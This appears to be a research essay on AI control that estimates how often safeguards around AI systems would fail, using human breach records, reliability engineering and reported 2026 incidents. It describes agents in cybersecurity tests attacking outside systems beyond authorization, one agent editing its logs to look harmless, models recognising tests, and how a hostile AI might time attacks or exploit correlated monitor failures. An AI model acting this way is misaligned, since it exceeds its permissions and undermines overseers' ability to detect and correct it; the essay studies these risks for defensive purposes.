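The judgements are most useful for deciding which attackers a reference class should include and whether to adjust a breach count up or down. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate advanced attacks. That is a good reason to raise the estimated breach rate for targets of interest to states, but it doesn't establish by how much.

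### Low, central and high priors

The table gives priors as hazard rates per system-year, before any adjustment for AI. None of the figures includes a correction for undetected breaches.

| Reference class and event | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exchange: any breach, including accidents and fraud | 13% | 20% | 29% | 27 breaches in 137 exchange-years (Moore and colleagues), with the 95% range |
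| Large exchange: theft of more than $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | Thefts from Bybit (February 2025) and Binance (October 2026), in an assumed 180 exchange-years, with the 95% range |
| Certificate authority: any hack | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 11 hacks (Serrano and colleagues); 57 authorities for the central figure, EFF's 600 for the low one, and the top of the 95% range with 57 for the high one |
| Certificate authority: serious breach | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.4% | Three breaches, with the same choices of authorities and range |
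| Classified network: serious breach | None | None | None | Known cases, but no list of comparable networks |
| Industrial control system: serious breach | None | None | None | Known cases, but no count of comparable sites or targets |

Of the four rows with numbers, the second is the weakest, because its 180 exchange-years come from assuming 20 large exchanges with an average of nine years each. The ranges are too narrow if breaches come in clusters, as they did when one hacker attacked several authorities in 2011. If only 30% of breaches became public, every rate would be more than three times as high.

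The central figures range from 0.5% to 20% a year, a fortyfold difference, and the highest figure overall is about 600 times the lowest. Much of this spread comes from differences in what counts as a system and what counts as a breach, which better statistics would not remove. Anyone who presents one of these numbers as the failure rate of hardened systems has to justify a reference class first, and no class in the table matches a new system in value, attackers, defences and period.

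A decision-maker may still want a single number, and for the coming year an average breach rate can be good enough. Someone who thinks annual breach rates of 0.5% and 20% are equally likely should expect a 91% chance of getting through the year without a breach, and using the average rate of about 10% gives 90%. Over ten years, the correct chance is 54%, but the average rate gives only 36%. Even the one-year figure depends on giving the two rates equal weight, which is a judgement about similarity that can't be derived from the breach counts.

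## Whether records of human attackers apply to AI systems

The central priors for a serious breach of a hardened system range from 0.5% to 20% a year, and all of them come from systems that people attacked. Applying them to safeguards around an AI system assumes five things: that the AI will attempt a breach at all, that its skill and speed are similar to a human attacker's, that it starts from a similar position, that it loses as little from a failed attempt, and that defenders can respond in similar ways.

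A breach rate is roughly the number of attempts a year (n) multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds (s). If q is the probability that an AI system is one that will make attempts, the chance of a breach within t years is

q × (1 − exp(−nst))

Skill and position mainly affect s, and the cost of failure affects n. The defender's means of responding can change all three quantities.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

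The nearest direct evidence comes from tests of AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so they can act over many steps. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against outside systems without authorization. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

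| Disclosed by | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | One incident, two models |
| OpenAI, at an outside tester | Before 29 July | Tester told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown | One incident |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | About three months or more for the earliest | Three incidents, in 6 of 141,006 runs |
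| Anthropic | January | August | At least six months | One incident, in one run |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | At most three days | 19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs |

The figures come from OpenAI's technical report on its July incident and its statement on outside testers (OpenAI, 2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September follow-up, and AISI's *Incident Report*. The incidents generally happened because test environments had more internet access than was safe, tasks were very hard or impossible as set, and agents kept looking for another way to finish them. To measure what the models could do, developers had also run them without some of the safeguards that protect their public products.

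The incidents are not independent, because five of the seven happened in tests built by one company, Irregular. The list also omits the attack on RubyGems in May. However, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

These tests do not measure sustained hostile intent. The agents were following instructions to attack something and went too far. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its four cases, but AISI saw one agent edit its earlier activity to look harmless. An AI system working against its developers would choose its own target and moment, behave well in tests, and try again after a failure. The delays in the table mostly measure how long it took to notice agents that weren't hiding, so defenders may take longer to notice a hostile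 system.

### Whether there is an attacker

Apart from the accidents at exchanges, every breach in the record had an attacker, but an AI system may never attempt a breach. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a system would try, and that its safeguards would then fail at a rate of 20% a year, should put the chance of a breach within five years at 6.3%. The chance never exceeds 10%, however long the system runs. Multiplying the two figures to get a constant rate of 2% a year would instead give 9.5% after five years and 63% after fifty.

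Years without a breach are also more informative under this premise. After five such years, the probability that the system would attempt a breach falls from 10% to about 4%. This inference fails if the system is waiting for a better opportunity, as some intruders in industrial networks appear to do.

Historical breach rates already average over periods when nobody was attacking, so multiplying them by q, the chance that an AI system is hostile, would count the absence of an attacker twice. For example, the rate of 1.7% a year for hacks of certificate authorities covers quiet years as well as 2011, when the rate was 16%. A figure such as 16% is a better starting point for the rate if there is an attacker, which can then be multiplied by q.

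The 2026 incidents bear on q because they show that an attempt doesn't require a hostile goal. Experts disagree about how significant this is. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell worries more about the people who give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took useful but unauthorised routes. The developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this and have not managed to, so Hobbhahn concludes that it is hard to fix.

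Mitchell's point is a good reason not to treat the incidents as evidence of a hidden agenda. But Hobbhahn's point matters more for AI control, because safeguards have to stop a harmful action whatever its cause. An agent with a strong tendency to finish an ordinary task can make the same attempt as a hostile agent, at least once.

How often AI systems take unsanctioned action depends greatly on the setting. It occurred in 10 of 122 runs at AISI, or about 8%, and in 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, mostly because AISI had deliberately given every agent internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which its models might have obtained it. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an AI system would act this way in ordinary work, where Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely.

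The model matters too. At AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models never did so in a combined 44 runs, which is compatible with a rate as high as 7%. These percentages are uncertain because some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left behind, so one such run made others more likely.

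People designing safeguards can leave out q because they need only the failure rate given an attempt. The full calculation is for deciding whether to run the system.

### Skill and speed

The strongest AI models are no longer much worse at hacking than the people who robbed exchanges, which was until recently the obvious objection to using human records. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder simulation, called Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

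AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The network followed many of the usual recommendations for defence and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, had no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for the two successful models and an older one.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
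|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success on this network is above 78%. They provide little evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. An AI system under control would face monitors and might have far fewer tools.

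The cost of an AI attack matters as much as its success rate. The lowest category on RAND's scale of attackers is an amateur with several days and $1,000. That budget would pay for about six runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost, excluding the cost of developing the model. The scale infers skill from budget, which worked when skill meant hiring people, but it now puts a very capable attacker in the lowest category.

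AI systems also do far more work in a calendar year than the human attackers behind the historical breach rates did. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents involved in unsanctioned activity at OpenAI over seven days in July. If each had worked for only ten hours, the total would have been 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

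#### How long unknown flaws survive

Defenders have better tools too, so whether AI raises the breach rate depends partly on who finds the remaining flaws first. Knowing how long flaws lasted in the past helps answer that.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart measured how long *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, stay unknown to the public. They studied more than 200 flaws from a private group that looked for them and wrote exploits between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found only about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's collection over a single year.

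Hidden flaws therefore survived for years, largely because few skilled people were looking in the same place. The figures come from a single group and predate AI that could search for flaws. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. People using the same model are also more likely to find the same flaws, so the old 5.7% rediscovery figure is probably much too low now.

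Giving attackers and defenders equally good AI tools can still raise the risk, at least for software already in service, because more flaws are found before the software is replaced. Suppose attackers have a 5% annual chance of finding a certain flaw first and defenders a 10% chance. Attackers will then find it first a third of the time, but it will take almost seven years on average for either side to find it. If the owner replaces the software after three years, the chance that attackers find the flaw first before then is about 12%. Now suppose that AI makes both sides ten times faster. The attackers' share is still a third, but one side or the other will almost always find the flaw within the three years, so the chance rises to 33%.

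Old flaws have to be cleared out only once, and defenders can remove some of them by searching before the software goes into service. After finding a flaw, defenders also have to distribute a repair, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

In the PHP emergency of October 2026, defenders found the flaws before attackers did. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models in audits and reported two critical flaws, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked before the release. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher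 had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass attacks.

AI helped the defenders find the flaws, and the feared wave of attacks had not been reported in the first five days. That is encouraging, but five days is a short time, and attacks may have gone unreported. The decoys show that working attacks existed within days of the fixes, so owners who usually take a month to install an update were exposed.

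RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a commentary arguing that if attackers and defenders can find vulnerabilities equally well, the advantage will move to areas where people still contribute something, such as insider threats. An AI system inside an organisation could have an insider's advantage too.

### Starting position

Human outsiders spend part of the recorded time to compromise getting into the network. That part doesn't apply to a deployed AI system, which already has access. For example, a company that uses one to write software may let it read the code, run programs and propose changes. The insider cases from classified networks are therefore a closer match.

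The record of human insiders may be too pessimistic a guide to AI systems. A developer can feasibly limit an AI system to the files it needs for a task, erase its memory afterward and record everything it does, which an employer can't easily do with an engineer. Robert Hanssen could look up whether the FBI was investigating him, but a developer can withhold information about monitoring from an AI system. The system may still work out some of it.

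Those limits must actually be in place, because the failure rate depends on what the AI system can reach, which may be more than its developer believes. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. OpenAI had intended its test environment to be isolated. AISI allowed internet access on purpose and concluded that it had not reconsidered this decision quickly enough as models improved.

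None of AISI's agents tried to break out of the sealed environment or attack AISI's own systems, but they had less reason to try because they already had a route to the internet.

AI agents also differ from human insiders in that many are copies of one model. If 100,000 independent users each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of betrayal a year, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one does so is 63% a year. If they were instead copies of a model that always behaved identically, the chance would stay at 1 in 100,000, but all the copies would betray at once. Real copies fall between these extremes. Mythos 5 acted outside AISI's limits in nine runs and stayed within them in 34, so sharing a model does not produce identical behaviour. Multiplying a rate by the number of copies or by the number of models would therefore give the wrong overall risk.

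### The cost of a failed attempt

North Korean hackers could fail 57 times against Binance in 2026 and still try again. An AI system may be able to fail only once, because its developer can shut it down and stop using the model. This is probably the strongest reason to think that records of human attackers are too pessimistic when applied to AI systems.

The size of the effect depends on how often a failure leads to withdrawal. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads to withdrawal with probability c. If the AI system keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance that it eventually succeeds is

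s/(s + (1 − s)c)

For s, the table uses Binance's record of one success in 58 attempts.

| Chance that a failure leads to withdrawal | Chance of an eventual breach |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 1.7% |

A developer who withdraws the model after half of its failures therefore faces a 3.4% chance of a breach instead of near certainty, even though the defences are no stronger. The benefit depends on somebody noticing a failure and acting on it.

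Two alerts at OpenAI did not prevent a later break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised the first alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the affected service offline and made repairs, but the tests resumed on 7 July. The activity that led to the break-in began the next day. OpenAI detected it on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced an intrusion.

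The people who handled the alerts saw a technical problem in a test that was supposed to involve hacking, so they had an innocent explanation for them. A hostile AI system could benefit from the same kind of explanation. The chance that defenders notice a failure, understand it and withdraw the model (c in the formula) may therefore be far lower than the chance of an alert.

OpenAI eventually deactivated and encrypted one of the two models, the research prototype that had done most of the damage, and restricted access to it (OpenAI (2026)). The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed in use, and AISI included it in tests later that month. Withdrawing a product that customers rely on is much more expensive than giving up a prototype that was never meant for release, so the developer is more tempted to repair the product and keep it in use.

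If a single failure is likely to lead to withdrawal, a capable opponent's best strategy is to wait for an opportunity with a high chance of success. It would make fewer attempts, but s, the chance that each one succeeds, would rise. A long period without incidents would then be less reassuring, because the defender would not get the warning that an outside hacker's many failures provide.

### What the defender can do

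An AI developer can put thousands of copies of a model in roughly the same tempting situation and count how many misbehave. By the rule of three, about 3,000 runs without misbehaviour are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model's rate of misbehaviour in that kind of situation is below one in 1,000. A bank that suspects an employee of theft can't run this test because it can't copy the employee.

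In Anthropic's investigation of the incidents, researchers returned to particular points in the records, changed the evidence in front of the model and ran it again. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic had largely accepted the models' statements about their beliefs in July, but in September it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let the task continue.

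One research model stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real, and Anthropic mentioned this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers reran the model from points in the record of that attack, it kept attacking most of the time, so the good outcome was probably luck. Investigators of a human crime could not have learned this, because they see only what the person did once.

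Developers can also retrain a model or replace it. Anthropic built a simulation of one incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If that difference carried over to real situations, it would be a much faster improvement than most defenders achieve against human attackers.

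An AI system's behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. If they recognised the test, the fall from 80% to 30% is weak evidence about behaviour outside tests, and 3,000 clean runs would show only that the model behaves well when it can tell that someone is checking.

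Anthropic's pre-release tests had also failed to reveal misbehaviour this severe. Testing on a huge scale doesn't help with situations that nobody has thought to include, and Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Complete records give AI developers another advantage over defenders who face human attackers, but developers still have to search them properly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set of runs with internet access that included the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records, in which software picked out 9.2 million for closer review, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

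Anthropic got mixed results when it applied its newer monitoring tools to the old incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they concluded from it that nothing real was at stake, which is not usually how human attackers escape detection.

Defenders can also stop the AI system while they improve their security. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its alert and paused its riskiest cyber tests, whereas a bank can't make criminals stop for two months while it improves its defenses. By 1 October, AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

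However, replacing models makes the breach rate harder to estimate. Each new model is partly a new opponent, so a clean record with one is weak evidence about the next. Mythos 5 did worse than the other models Anthropic tested, including newer ones, so the risk doesn't rise or fall steadily from one model to the next.

### The effect on the prior

The table sets out how each difference changes a prior drawn from human attackers.

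| Premise | Effect on the prior | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| There is an attacker | Down, but not when designing safeguards for an AI system that does try | How often AI systems attempt harm in ordinary work |
| Skill and speed are comparable | Up for the most capable models | How well they do against defenders who are watching |
| Position is comparable | Up compared with outsiders; unclear compared with human insiders | Whether real access matches intended access |
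| Attempts are equally cheap | Down if failures lead to withdrawal | How often defenders understand and act on an alert |
| The defender's means are comparable | Probably down | Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour elsewhere |

The upward pressure from skill has the best evidence, because official evaluators have measured it directly, though without active defenders. The downward pressures depend more on what developers do. For example, being able to withdraw a model helps little if the developer ignores alerts, and running thousands of tests reveals little if the model can easily recognise them.

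Nobody has measured these effects well enough to combine them into one correction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that skill and position together multiply the failure rate by between 3 and 30, and that withdrawal and testing together divide it by between 2 and 50. A prior of 1% a year, given an attacker, could then become anything from 0.06% to 15%. A human breach rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the failure rate of AI safeguards.

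The most useful missing evidence would come from tests that combine these conditions. AISI measured models' skill with nobody defending, and Anthropic tested its monitors on models that weren't trying to evade them. A better estimate would come from giving a capable model the access it would have at work and instructing it to defeat its developer's actual safeguards over a period of weeks. Even then, q would remain unknown, because a model that attacks when instructed may never do so otherwise.

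## What a given failure rate implies for AI control

What a failure rate implies depends on how many AI systems will run under the safeguards and for how long. Here, a *deployment* is one AI system working in one organisation under one set of safeguards, and a *deployment-year* is one deployment running for a year. For these rates, we assume that the system would try to get past its safeguards.

### Duration and scale

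At a hazard of 5% a year, one deployment has a 61% chance of lasting ten years without a serious breach. Ten independent deployments have the same chance of all lasting one year, because both cases add up to ten deployment-years. If N deployments run for t years at a constant hazard of λ, the chance that they all hold is

exp(−λNt)

| Annual hazard | 1 deployment, 1 year | 10 deployments, 1 year | 10 deployments, 5 years | 100 deployments, 5 years |
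|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 14% | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 95% | 61% | 8% | Practically zero |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.02% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The central priors from human breach records run from 0.5% to 20% a year. A 99% chance that ten deployments all last five years without a serious breach requires a hazard of about 0.02% a year per deployment, which is 1/25 of the lowest prior.

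Real deployments may not fail independently, since many will use the same model and safeguards. At a hazard of 5% a year, ten independent deployments would have an 8% chance of all lasting five years. If the ten always failed together, that chance would rise to 78%, but there would also be a 22% chance of all ten failing at once during those five years.

An annual failure rate also doesn't show how often the safeguards have to work. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes a failure rate over time from a probability of failure on demand. The second suits equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A monitor that has to stop harmful actions is similar. If an AI system attempts two harmful actions a year, an annual hazard of 0.0002 allows the safeguards to fail once in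 10,000 attempts. If it attempts 1,000 a year, they can fail only once in five million.

The same arithmetic applies to aviation. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

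### What a clean record can prove

By the rule of three, it would take about 15,000 deployment-years without a breach, such as 1,500 deployments running for ten years each, to show with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 0.0002 per year. If the safeguards were poor, the trial itself would cause real breaches.

Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in Bayesian terms. Suppose an observer starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate and watches a system run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will last for a further time t is then

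t₀/(t₀ + t)

After ten clean years, the system has a 91% chance of lasting one more year but only a 50% chance of lasting another ten. A 99% chance of getting through 50 more deployment-years requires 4,950 clean ones. This is less than the 15,000 given by the rule of three because the formula averages over all possible rates, while the rule of three requires 95% confidence that the rate meets the target.

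An observer who is confident before testing needs less of it, but then most of the assurance comes from that prior confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. A developer's good track record doesn't justify so strong a belief. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes out of ten.

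In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to directly test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still be poor evidence about the rate.

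Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for software that acts rarely in service but that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. This exception might partly apply to AI safeguards. Suppose 1,000 risky situations arise in each deployment per year. Then 15,000 deployment-years contain 15 million of them, and 1,000 copies of the model could work through them in about ten days at one minute per situation.

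Such a test is only as good as its resemblance to real use. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether the test environment was realistic and whether testers could reliably tell a success from a failure. An AI model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

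Repairing flaws as they turn up helps, but with diminishing returns. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a military-style command and control system, testers increased the total running time almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. The flaws that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures rarely and take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the flaws each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new flaw, and testing can give confidence in the repaired software only after another long run.

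A record of operation without failures also becomes weaker evidence when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a worked example about self-driving vehicles, in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting counted as much as about 120 in another. The figure depends on the assumptions, but a developer who moves safeguards to a new model or a new kind of work should expect the earlier record to count for less.

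Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that don't separate types of failure can also support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In one of their hypothetical logs, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. Its overall error rate is 0.008%, but if only 20 of those decisions involved a real danger, it missed 10% of the dangers.

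### Evidence from design

One reply is that nobody certifies an aircraft by its record alone. Engineers also examine how it was built. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed a way to count that evidence. Let p be the probability that the software has no fault capable of causing a serious failure, and f the chance that it fails on each use if it does have one. The probability of surviving n uses is

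p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If inspection and analysis justify 99% confidence that the software is fault-free, its chance of survival stays at or above 99% however long it runs.

Regulators certify an aircraft type after perhaps 1,000 test flights, though it might go on to make 100 million flights or more. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators initially need enough confidence only for the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

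Evidence about a system's design can greatly raise the estimated chance that its safeguards will keep holding. Suppose that, before deployment, this evidence supports a 90% chance that an AI system's safeguards have no exploitable flaw, and they then hold for ten deployment-years. If any flaw would create a constant risk of breach per year, the chance that they hold for another ten is at least 97%, whatever the size of that risk. Without the design evidence, the earlier formula gives 50%.

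Design evidence can also help when many tests are variations on one test, which makes a long run of passes weaker evidence than it seems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example in which an assessor's cautious confidence that failures stay below a limit eventually falls as passes accumulate, presumably because the tests start to look like repetitions. Confidence does not fall this way in a second example, a nuclear protection system simple enough that it might have no faults.

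For AI control, a figure like 90% is hard to justify. The US weapons testers mentioned earlier found serious vulnerabilities in nearly every major programme they tested, so a new hardened system probably has flaws. A mathematical proof would help, but as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They recommend putting the critical functions into separate, simple parts that are easier to check. A small program that enforces a spending limit might justify 90% confidence, but a monitor that is itself a large AI model is far too complicated to analyse that way today.

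Rushby and colleagues offered their account as a theory to be tested, and suggested asking certifiers what values of p they would accept. Their account concerns accidental failures. An aircraft's software doesn't face an opponent looking for an input that breaks it, so six months without a failure are stronger evidence of reliability for an aircraft than for a system whose opponent may be waiting to attack.

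### Layers that fail together

Several safeguards together might be good enough even if no single one can be. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 1,000 attempts, on average. This result depends heavily on the layers failing independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event or flaw that defeats several layers at once, and even a few such failures can account for most of the cases in which every layer fails.

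Nuclear engineers have a simple way to estimate this, the *beta-factor* method. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. If each of three layers fails with probability Q, the chance that all three fail is

((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

With Q and β both at 10%, the risk is 0.0007 + 0.01, or about 1 in 93. The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of that risk.

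| Change to the layers | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared causes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers, 1% of failures shared | 1 in 508 |
| Three layers, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 93 |
| Four layers, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 99 |
| Three layers, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 171 |
| Three layers, 50% of failures shared | 1 in 20 |

Adding a fourth layer barely reduces the risk, while halving the shared fraction nearly halves it. A developer who can afford only one improvement might therefore do better to make the existing layers more independent than to add another.

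The method is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every layer. According to a handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, plant studies have mostly replaced it with models that also include partial failures, though it remains useful when data are scarce. If a cause that defeats two layers defeats the third only half the time, one of these newer models gives about 1 in 156 instead of 1 in 93. That is still more than six times the figure for layers that fail independently.

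#### Experiments with separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same missile-defence program without consulting one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

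In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one fairly small program and did not show that multiple versions are useless.

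*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance test. These programs failed together on 429 cases out of a million, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, but many of the shared mistakes came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions they all received.

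Redundancy still helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the combinations had no failures. If the failures had been independent, the average would have been below one.

Buying safeguards from different suppliers may not solve this problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Forecasting differs from monitoring, and some of the questions may have appeared in the training data. But all three companies train on much of the same public text, and models that act as monitors could also share much of their training text.

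#### Hard cases

Layers can also fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose each of three layers misses 1% of ordinary attempts and 91% of hard ones, and a tenth of all attempts are hard. Each layer then fails 10% of the time on average, but all three fail together about once in 13 attempts, even if their failures are independent within each kind of attempt. An opponent who made only hard attempts would succeed about 75% of the time.

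Testing can easily miss this dependence. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran both for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure, so they might conclude that the programs were independent when the real risk was about 1,000 times higher than independence implies. It is better to look directly for causes of failure that the layers share. At DigiNotar, for instance, the same intruder controlled both the signing servers and the logs that should have exposed their misuse.

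### Holding for long enough

Safeguards don't have to resist forever if someone will notice the attack and stop it. The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, built a set of formulas on this idea. The basic condition is

P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds once an attack begins, D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to respond effectively. The protection can be quite weak if detection and response are fast.

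Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window breaks at the first blow, so the protection time, P, is zero. If detection by the alarm (D) takes one second and the police response (R) takes two minutes, the thieves have 121 seconds. He recommends setting P to zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure it reliably there. The attacker then has D + R, called the *exposure*, and the owner should ask how much damage someone could do in that time. In his example of a network that detects an attack in ten seconds, the exposure is more than nine minutes, nearly all of it spent reaching the right person and fixing the problem.

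Safe makers can measure P. UL (2009), an American testing organisation, lists classes of burglary-resistant safe from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. The first number in each class name is how many minutes of working time the safe must resist, according to the dealer Safe & Vault Store. Testers study the safe's drawings beforehand, and the clock can stop while they change tools, as American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* explains. A buyer can compare the rating with the time guards need to arrive.

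A similar rating for AI safeguards would be useful but harder to trust. Steel resists a known set of tools in roughly the same way each time, but a software flaw can cut the protection time from months to seconds once an attacker knows about it.

Nuclear sites apply the same condition under the name *timely detection*. Once the first alarm sounds, guards must be able to arrive before the intruder finishes. Planners look for the last point on each route an intruder could take where an alarm would still give the guards enough time, and the condition must hold on every route.

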